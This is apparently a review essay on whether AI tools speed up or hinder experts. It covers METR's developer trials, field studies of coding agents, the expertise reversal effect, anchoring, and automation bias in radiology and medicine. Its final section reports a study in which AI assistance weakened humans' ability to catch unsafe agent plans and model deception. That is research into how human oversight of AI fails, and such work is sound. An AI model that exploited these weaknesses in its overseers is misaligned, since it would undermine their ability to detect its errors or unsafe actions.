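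One of several solutions METR proposed is to run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. Developers might agree to submit all their work for one week when they wouldn't do so for several months. Of the proposals, this would address withheld tasks most directly while keeping experts on their own projects. But a one-week trial leaves out long tasks, and developers will have to be paid more to work without AI as the tools improve.

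Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from choosing what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each person one Anthropic model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

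No developer in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot measures only the gain from a better model. To measure the gain from having AI at all, researchers would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI. The shared task also takes developers away from code they know well, and that familiarity was one of the most likely causes of the original slowdown.

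METR could also randomly assign each developer to do all their tasks with AI or all of them without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, since they might have to work without it throughout. The results would also be noisier, because developers differ in speed and researchers could no longer compare each person's tasks done with AI to those done without it.

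In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 400 social scientists two months of Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. They recruited only people who had not yet adopted coding agents, so nobody had to give one up. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

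Access to Claude Code changed behaviour only modestly. For example, 34% of the people given access used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. The effect of using the tool could therefore be much larger than the effect of having access to it. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. And because the trial left out people who had already adopted agents, it can't show what the most committed users gain.

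The cheapest alternative is to study records of people's work with agents. Amy Deng did this for METR (2026) in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, which she measured by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. She counted each period only once even if someone was directing several agents, which avoids the double counting that was a problem in the trial.

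The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Deng treats this as a rough upper limit on the true benefit because people use agents on tasks where they expect them to help, including some they would not otherwise have done. Deng could check the model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and most were longer. The research group Epoch AI similarly used language models to study engineers working on the code for Codex, and also regards its figures as an upper bound.

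The person with the largest time saving in Deng's analysis ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six ran between about 1.1 and 1.5. Deng suggests that METR's trials may understate what AI can do because they had developers complete tasks one at a time. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the difference, and some of the extra tasks may have had little value.

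### What large field studies add

Several large studies in 2026 followed developers in their normal jobs. They avoid METR's problem, since nobody had to give up AI, but none assigned the tools at random.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what early adopters would have produced without one. Adopters completed 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if adoption had happened in October 2025, which makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead. Microsoft engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is the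 gain from adding agents to those tools, not the gain over working without AI.

The gain extended beyond newcomers. Engineers who had been at Microsoft for five to 15 years completed 21.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one. The increase was even larger for those who had been there longer. Comparing engineers with themselves rules out fixed differences between people. But engineers may use agents more in weeks when their work is suited to agents, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result an association. They work for a company that sells AI coding tools.

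*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from 718 firms. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%, but the number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. A developer may therefore work faster with an agent while a colleague spends more time checking the results. METR's trials would miss that extra time because they counted only the author's time.

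*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Estimates from inside AI companies are higher and harder to check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this means for research output in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. In the simplest version, a researcher's output rises by

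$$U = M^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5, but if AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the estimate drops to around two. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with internal access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

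At the end of 2026, the evidence suggests that agents help most experienced developers produce code faster, but it is much less clear how much this increases their output of useful software. METR's February figures are still its latest randomised comparison of such developers with and without AI, but they are too distorted to show the size of the benefit. The 19% slowdown from early 2025 is not a reliable estimate for current tools.

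The evidence is weakest for experts working on old, complex projects, which is where METR found the slowdown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a "2x" mandate, found no significant differences between junior and senior engineers in how much they gained from AI. But output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

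## Guidance and drafts that experts do not need

The expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners hinders experts, may explain why METR's developers slowed down most on familiar tasks. Psychologists have tested the effect many times since the late 1990s, but their experiments measured how much people learned from fixed lessons, not how well they did a job with a tool they could ignore.

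### Why an explanation can get in an expert's way

The usual explanation of the effect comes from cognitive load theory. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory holds far more, and it stores knowledge in organised structures called schemas, which let a person treat many details as a single item. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant*, a paper on the theory, gives the example of the equation $x - 3 = 2$. A student new to algebra has to keep track of every symbol and how the symbols relate, while someone with practice sees one familiar problem and knows the next step.

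People also use schemas to decide what to do. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains that beginners without a schema have to search by trial and error, which can fill working memory and leave little room for learning. A good explanation takes the place of the missing schema. An expert who reads the same explanation has to check it against the schema they already have, which uses up working memory without adding anything they needed.

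People with partial knowledge do best with help on only the parts they don't know. The effect of help also depends on how difficult the task is. In one experiment that Kalyuga reviews, middle-school students used a simulation of how gases behave, with or without pictures such as a burner to represent temperature. When students had to follow two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. With three quantities, the pictures helped both groups. By the same logic, help might hinder an expert on routine work but benefit them on a problem at the limit of their ability.

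### The apprentice experiments

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested the theory in *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (2000). They taught trade apprentices to read a chart that gives the correct speed for a drilling machine or lathe, and compared lesson formats at each stage of training. *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial for learning* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes the materials. One group saw the chart with a list of steps. When an apprentice clicked on a step, a recorded voice explained it (for example, how to find the range of cutting speeds for bronze) while the screen highlighted the relevant part. The other group saw only the chart. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test and rated how difficult the lesson had been.

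Before training, the apprentices who heard the explanations scored much higher than those who saw only the chart. After intensive practice, the two groups scored about the same. After still more practice, the chart-only group scored higher and found its version easier, although beginners had found it harder.

The table compares this result with two others from the same research programme. The numbers are effect sizes on a scale like that of Hedges' g, and a positive number means the extra guidance helped.

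| Skill | Guidance compared with less guidance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical wiring, operation and troubleshooting (1998) | Text inside the diagram, or diagram alone | +1.67 | −0.44 |
| Electrical wiring, fault-finding (1998) | Text inside the diagram, or diagram alone | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Cutting-speed charts (2000) | Spoken explanation, or chart alone | +1.18 | −0.62 |
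| Programs for relay circuits (2001) | Worked examples, or solving problems | +0.90 | +0.23 |

*Effect sizes from the review by Kalyuga.*

The groups were small, with 17 to 38 people in each comparison. In the chart experiment, the apprentices also lost control of the pace as they gained practice. At first they clicked through the steps in their own time, but at the last stage the voice started immediately and ran without a break, and both groups had 45 seconds with the lesson. The experiment therefore can't show whether practice alone would have reversed the result. Kalyuga thought control mattered and advised designers to let experienced learners switch the explanations off.

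Reading experiments give that advice some support. Fifth-grade students understood a text better when definitions of hard words appeared directly above the words, while university students did better with a glossary at the end. Both groups got the same definitions, but a glossary is much easier to skip. If the same applies to AI tools, suggestions that appear inside an expert's work should do more harm than a chat window the expert has to open.

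### Full and partial reversal

Researchers use "expertise reversal" for two results with different practical consequences. Let $d_N$ be the effect of guidance on novices and $d_E$ its effect on experts. In a partial reversal, $0 \leq d_E < d_N$, so guidance helps experts less than novices but does not harm them. In a full reversal, $d_E < 0$, so experts do worse with guidance than without it.

Kalyuga's review reports the gap $d_N - d_E$ for each study, but a partial reversal and a full reversal can have almost the same gap. For the relay-circuit programs, the gap is 0.90 − 0.23 = 0.67, and the reversal is partial because $d_E$ is still positive. In a study of engineering students, putting worked examples before practice problems instead of after them had an effect of 0.33 for novices and −0.37 for more knowledgeable students. The gap is 0.70, but the reversal is full because $d_E$ is negative.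 A company deciding whether to give a tool to its best staff needs to know $d_E$, because a partial reversal is no reason to withhold the tool.

Full reversals are also harder to establish. In an experiment on teaching people to use a database program, worked examples had a negative effect (−0.31) on the more knowledgeable students, but there were only 15 of them, and the review describes the result as no difference.

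Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled the research in *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025). They found 60 studies with 176 effect sizes from almost 6,000 people, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Learning and the Brain's account for teachers. On average, beginners learned more with extra help, and more knowledgeable learners learned more with less of it. This full reversal makes it unlikely that the apprentice results were a fluke of small samples.

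The "experts" in these studies were rarely experts in the ordinary sense. The apprentices had a few weeks of training in one narrow task. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested 93 students on statistical data analysis, and its "experts" were those whose introductory text contained extra examples and illustrations. Further explanations produced a reversal on questions that required students to apply what they had learned, but not on memory questions. *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant* argues that full reversals become more likely as the difference in expertise grows. If so, people with ten years in a profession should show the effect more strongly than these students, but studies of students can't confirm that.

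### From lessons to work

Some of the classic results are about learning, so they are weak evidence about performance on the job. Trained apprentices learned more from solving problems than from studying worked examples, perhaps partly because producing an answer strengthens memory of it. Someone who has an AI tool solve a problem misses that practice but still gets the solution. The harm would appear later, when they work without the tool, and the tool could still improve their performance on the current task.

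The experiments with redundant text and narration are closer to AI assistance, because the extra material takes effort to process. For this effort to make an expert worse at a job, the tool's output must mostly repeat what the expert already knows. The expert must also read it anyway, perhaps because they can't tell whether it is useful until they have, and reading it must take more effort than it saves. The last condition is the most doubtful, because an AI draft, unlike an explanation of a wiring diagram, can do part of the job even if the expert learns nothing from it.

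A simple model shows when a draft would slow someone down. Suppose a task takes $t$ minutes by hand. Reading and checking a draft takes $r$ minutes, and correcting a usable draft takes $f$. A share $q$ of drafts are usable, and after an unusable one the person does the task by hand. The average time with AI is

$$r + qf + (1-q)t,$$

so AI slows the person down when $r > q(t - f)$.

Suppose reading a draft takes 8 minutes, correcting a usable one takes 6, and half the drafts are unusable and must be redone by hand. On average, a beginner who needs 60 minutes by hand would take 41 with AI, while an expert who needs 20 would take 21. The drafts are equally good for both, but the expert has much less time to save. If 90% of the drafts were usable, the expert would take about 15 minutes, which saves time, though less than the beginner would save. In this model, an expert's result depends on the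 tool as well as the person, so a slowdown with early-2025 tools could disappear as drafts improve.

The model leaves out some differences between beginners and experts. Experts probably check drafts faster, and beginners may accept drafts they should reject. The model also assumes that experts keep using a tool that slows them down, as METR's developers did.

AI output may require more mental effort than a textbook explanation because it is less likely to be correct. White and colleagues measured extra load in students using a chatbot, which is a sign of this, but their study included no experts for comparison.

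### Anchoring on a finished draft

A draft can also make an expert's writing worse through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Unlike accepting wrong advice, anchoring can do harm even if the draft contains no errors.

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements. Some worked without AI. Others used a language model as a "ghostwriter", which wrote the main text, or as a "sounding board", which commented on the person's draft. Chen and Chan then ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

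Using a model as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit overall and made the experts' ads worse. Using the same kind of model as a sounding board improved the non-experts' ads and closed the gap between them and the experts. A study that only compared people with and without AI would have combined these effects.

Chen and Chan analysed the wording of the ads and attributed the experts' loss to anchoring. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reinterprets the experiment, describes the model's drafts as steering experts towards generic solutions. This fits language models' tendency to produce common phrasing unless someone asks for something else. A generic ad may be better than a beginner's first attempt but worse than an experienced copywriter's own work. When non-experts had feedback from the model, their ads became closer in meaning to the experts' ads.

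People who used the model as a sounding board wrote before seeing its contribution, but they also did more of the writing and received comments instead of finished text, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing a draft too early caused the harm. A final ad that closely resembles the model's draft could also mean that the writer didn't bother to change it. Clicks come from real readers, but they measure whether an ad attracts attention, not whether it sells anything. The experiment also used models from several generations ago, whose drafts may have been more generic than those of current models.

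Other evidence suggests that seeing AI text doesn't always hurt. Cao (2025) had 100 people write short Twitter ads for a student thesis, *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance*. Independent raters preferred human ads to AI ads, yet people wrote better ads after reading AI examples. But some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, since the writers were revising. The study also didn't single out experts.

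In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. They told PsyPost that almost all of the gain in creativity went to the least creative writers (*New study on AI assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*). The most creative writers gained little but did not get worse, so this is a partial reversal. The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Anchoring could explain this similarity, which scoring each story separately would not reveal.

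In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay rated their work as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without one did, yet they were about as satisfied. Those who used the model only for information or advice gave ratings similar to those of people without it. This fits the distinction between using a model as a ghostwriter and using it as a sounding board. However, participants were rating their own essays, and heavy and light users may have differed before they started.

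### Stopping when the work is good enough

AI can also change how long a person keeps trying. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, with 219 professional and student artists in August and September 2024. Each artist drew two illustrations for passages from novels on the same day, with up to 150 minutes for each. All drew the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, a program that turns text into images, and the other 51 again worked without AI.

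The artists recorded themselves working, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve expert judges, who didn't know which pictures involved AI, scored the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100, with at least five judges for each picture. Artists earned 100 yuan plus a chance at one of eight prizes per task, worth 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. The researchers estimated the effect of access as

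$$(\bar{Y}_{T2} - \bar{Y}_{T1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C2} - \bar{Y}_{C1}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome, $T$ and $C$ are the groups with and without AI access, and 1 and 2 are the two tasks. Subtracting the control group's change removes the average effect of tiredness or practice.

Artists who used AI reached an average score of 53 within 15 minutes, compared with an hour when they worked without it. After that, they improved more slowly with AI. Their further gains were indistinguishable from zero by 60 minutes, while pictures made without AI kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the quality of pictures made with and without AI was not significantly different.

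Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. Without AI, most artists worked until close to the time limit. With it, many stopped at around an hour, when extra work had almost stopped improving the picture. Artists were more likely to stop after a 15-minute period with little improvement, and this was about equally true with and without AI. The tool seems to have changed how much they gained from another 15 minutes of work, but not how willing they were to spend time on quality.

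The evidence that quality suffered is much weaker. On average, access to AI raised quality by 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.25). Chen, Gong and colleagues emphasise the 36% of artists who scored lower on the second picture and conclude that AI's effect on motivation outweighed its benefits for them. But artists' scores vary from one picture to the next anyway, and in the control group the two scores correlated at only 0.43. With that much variation, a tool that raised everyone's quality by 0.15 standard deviations would still leave about 44% with a lower second score, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the average would otherwise stay the same between tasks.

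Some artists may well have given up quality to save time, but the experiment doesn't show how many. The researchers point out that 30 of those 36 percentage points came from artists who had spent less time. But 77% of all the artists spent less time, so about 28 of the 36 would have come from that group even if time and quality were unrelated. And if pictures made with AI had mostly stopped improving after an hour, stopping then would have made them only slightly worse.

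The sample also provides little evidence about top professionals. The artists' average age was about 23, they had roughly two years of work experience, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. Those who scored lowest on the first picture gained most from AI, but the differences between skill levels were not significant, and artists of all levels cut their time by similar amounts.

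### Telling the three causes apart

Redundant information, anchoring and reduced effort affect time and quality differently. Redundant information mainly slows experts down, and if they have enough time, their work should be just as good. Anchoring makes the work worse because the draft takes the place of a better idea, and this can happen even when the draft saves time. Reduced effort saves time, but lowers quality only if more effort would have improved the work.

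Reduced effort can't be the main explanation for METR's result, because the developers spent longer on their tasks. Redundant information fits better, especially since the slowdown was larger on familiar work. But much of the lost time went on drafts that were unusable, not just unnecessary. Anchoring could explain the fall in the expert copywriters' clicks, but so could reduced effort. Recordings like those of the illustrators would help distinguish the two, because an anchored writer might spend an hour polishing the model's idea, while one saving effort would accept it after five minutes.

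The causes also call for different remedies. Letting experts switch a tool off reduces redundant reading, provided they can tell when it isn't helping. Rewarding quality more should increase effort, but it won't stop an idea that experts have already seen from influencing them. Having experts write their own version first should reduce anchoring, but comparing the two versions adds to the redundant reading.

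## When experts follow a tool that is wrong

Wrong advice does more obvious harm than anchoring on a sound draft, because a person who would have answered correctly may accept the tool's mistake. This is called automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026).

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on a false prompt, such as when a doctor calls a healthy woman back for tests because software marked a harmless shadow on her scan. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool did not flag, such as when the doctor overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing.

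A tool that causes both kinds of error can still improve a person's average performance if most of its advice is right. Whether an expert performs worse with the tool depends on how often it is wrong and how much its advice changes the expert's answers.

### How right and wrong advice add up

A person's accuracy with a tool is

$$A = pR + (1-p)W,$$

where $p$ is the share of cases on which the tool is right, $R$ is the person's accuracy on those cases, and $W$ is their accuracy on the cases where the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool is right about 80% of scans and two readers use it.

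| | Weaker reader, alone → with tool | Stronger reader, alone → with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scans where the tool is right (80%) | 78% → 85% | 86% → 90% |
| Scans where the tool is wrong (20%) | 63% → 45% | 81% → 60% |
| All scans | 75% → 77% | 85% → 84% |

*Share of scans read correctly, using invented figures.*

The tool helps the weaker reader and harms the stronger one, even though the stronger reader still gets more scans right when the tool is wrong. Without the tool, the stronger reader would read 81% of those scans correctly, so bad advice can turn more of their correct readings into errors. They also make fewer errors that good advice could correct.

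If $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the person's accuracy on the same two groups of scans without the tool, then

$$\text{uplift} = p(R - R_0) - (1-p)(W_0 - W).$$

The tool helps the weaker reader if it is right more than 72% of the time, and the stronger reader if it is right more than 84% of the time. A tool that was right 90% of the time would help both, provided they didn't check it less carefully as they came to trust it.

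Many studies of automation bias measure only $R$ and $W$, and the gap between them can mislead. In the example, the gap is 40 points for the reader the tool helps and 30 points for the reader it harms. Researchers also need readings made without the tool to show whether people would be better off without it.

### Older software that marked mammograms

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) provides the clearest sign that one tool can help weaker experts and harm stronger ones. It re-analysed a British trial of ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty professionals, 30 of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. They read each mammogram twice, with and without the marks, in random order. The original researchers had found no significant average effect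 on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for tests.

Povyakalo and colleagues looked for effects hidden by that average. They scored each reader's skill without the software as

$$s = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalled and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader did not recall. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then fitted regressions that let the effect of the marks vary with both scores.

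With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one extra cancer per reader on average. The six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about two fewer per reader.

The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. The six best readers caught 40% of the difficult cancers without the software and about 26% with it, which is less than the 29% that the other readers caught without it.

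The result for the best readers is much less secure than its interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects appeared, and the interval doesn't account for that. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without the software, so some of the drop with it could be regression to the mean. If their whole advantage on difficult cancers had been luck, their scores would have dropped by about 11 points on another reading even without the software's marks. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean mattered, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak evidence of no relationship.

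The analysis also does not show that automation bias was the cause. If it was, the loss should have been concentrated among cancers that the software failed to mark. For the six best readers, the change on those cancers alone was not statistically significant, but there were so few readings that a real effect could easily have been missed.

An earlier experiment tested the effect of missing marks more directly. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the same software had missed. Twenty readers saw the mammograms with the software's output. They did so poorly that the researchers then had 19 other readers look at the same mammograms without the output.

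When the software left a cancer case completely unmarked, readers using it recalled 21% of the women, while readers without it recalled 46%. When it marked only the wrong places, readers using it recalled 53% and those without it recalled 66%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but even with those excluded, the recall rates for unmarked cases were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

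The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software contained more radiologists, so lower qualifications probably don't explain its worse results. But it also recalled 81% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, compared with 90% in the other group. Missing marks can't explain that difference, though chance could. If it reflects a general reluctance to recall women, the effect of missing marks would be closer to 16 points than 25.

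The readers may have had good reason to treat the absence of marks as a sign that a mammogram was normal. When they used the software in the earlier trial, it marked most cancers and many harmless areas too, so a mammogram with no marks was quite likely to be normal. Nobody told them that the software would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, and several didn't notice. Their habit may have been reasonable for ordinary screening and harmful only in this experiment.

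Evidence from ordinary screening is mixed. 2 Minute Medicine (2015) summarises a study in which radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without marking software. But among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times as high with it (0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers alone would catch about 78% with the software. The women screened with the software may have differed from those screened without it, so this comparison is weaker evidence of harm than a randomised trial would be.

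### Missed cancers and false alarms with newer AI

Modern AI systems make fewer mistakes than ImageChecker, but readers can still follow the ones they make. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten readers looked at mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

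The readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39% when they used the tool. Their specificity on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. So the readers missed many more of these cancers with the tool, but its false prompts did not lead them to flag more healthy women.

The drop in sensitivity and the rise in specificity could have the same cause. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so anything that made them less willing to recall women in that round would have produced both changes. A general reluctance to recall should also have lowered their sensitivity on cancers that the AI had found, so checking that would help separate it from the effect of the AI's mistakes.

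Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Each fixation was also slightly shorter with AI. These differences are only a few per cent, so reduced attention may explain just part of the fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested the same two explanations in 2004.

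Experience seems to protect people better against false prompts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI. The table compares how readers did when the AI was wrong in that experiment and in the mammography studies.

| Tool's mistake | Readers | Correct without tool | Correct with tool |
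|---|---|---|---|
| Left a cancer case unmarked | Mammogram readers, 2004 | 46% | 21% |
| Missed a cancer | Mammogram readers, 2026 | 71% | 39% |
| Flagged a healthy breast | Mammogram readers, 2026 | 21% | 39% |
| Flagged a harmless brain vessel | Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Flagged a harmless brain vessel | Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Flagged a harmless brain vessel | Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

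*For brain vessels, "correct" means giving the lowest rating for suspicion of an aneurysm.*

The brain-scan figures come from only 30 readings per group, but the pattern makes sense. When an AI tool marks something falsely, an expert can examine that spot and use their knowledge to reject the mark. When the tool wrongly marks nothing, the expert can only catch the mistake by searching the whole image as carefully as they would have without it.

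But experts sometimes accept positive suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

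Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade on 82% of mammograms when the AI tool suggested the right grade and 46% when it suggested the wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. When the suggested grade was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than either of the more experienced groups did.

Dratsch and colleagues didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so their experiment shows that radiologists followed wrong advice but not that they would have done better alone. Suppose the very experienced group would have graded 75% correctly alone, and that their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same. A tool would then lower their overall accuracy only if it was right less than 80% of the time. If they would have graded 80% correctly alone, the tool would have to be right about 94% of the time to avoid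 lowering it.

### Flawed advice to physicians and consultants

Language models give whole answers with reasons, which may make their mistakes more persuasive than a wrong mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material.

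Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 85% for physicians offered error-free advice and 73% for those offered flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (8 to 20). The group offered flawed advice also got the first-choice diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18 points.

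The effect of each error was probably larger than 14 points. If the flawed recommendations affected only the three cases they appeared in, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who did lost around 40 points on the flawed cases. This calculation is rough, because an obvious error in one case might have made a physician more careful with the next.

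The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a training course. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that it made physicians worse. Physicians without AI might have scored above or below 73%. A real model also wouldn't be seriously wrong in exactly half its cases.

People may also be unable to tell when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students noticed that the AI had changed their answers, but seemingly not whether it had improved them.

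In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed one business problem so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend an investment using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed what the figures appeared to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, while those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Consultants given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting did worse than those given only GPT-4.

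This is a real case of negative uplift among skilled professionals, but the task was chosen because the model would fail at it. In the formula, $p$ was close to zero, so the experiment measured the harm from wrong advice and almost none of the benefit from right advice. Current models would probably solve the investment problem, so the 19 points don't describe today's tools. The consultants' willingness to accept a plausible wrong answer may persist with newer models.

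### Catching an AI's mistakes

Wrong advice is a particular problem when a person's job is to check an AI system, because the cases where the system is wrong are the ones that matter most. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 people and 3,957 questions. Participants judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether a statement was true.

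Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid the model's confidence scores to discourage people from copying the answer with the highest confidence. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those for which its confidence was high. People then edited its answers and completed the rest.

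| Assistance | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Partly completed subtasks (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

*Human accuracy without and with assistance, calculated from the figures of Shi and colleagues.*

Overall accuracy barely changed with Sonnet's help because two large effects nearly cancelled out. People agreed with the model more often when it was right, which raised accuracy by 4.8 points, but they also corrected it less often when it was wrong, which lowered it by 5.6 points.

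Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of questions correctly. People working alone were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe could have reached 78%. When people had Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of all questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong was only about 7%. The assistance therefore removed almost half of the corrections that made human checking worthwhile.

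Listing alternative answers did little to help people find the mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values. On detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, people's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with Sonnet and 85% with Gemini. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so they may have become more willing to approve plans of either kind.

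Shi and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, so the results are not about experts. They describe their comparisons as observational, so the assistance might not account for all the differences between the conditions. "Model wrong" refers to the answer each model gave when tested separately, which wasn't always the advice people saw. For example, on two sets of questions the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not.

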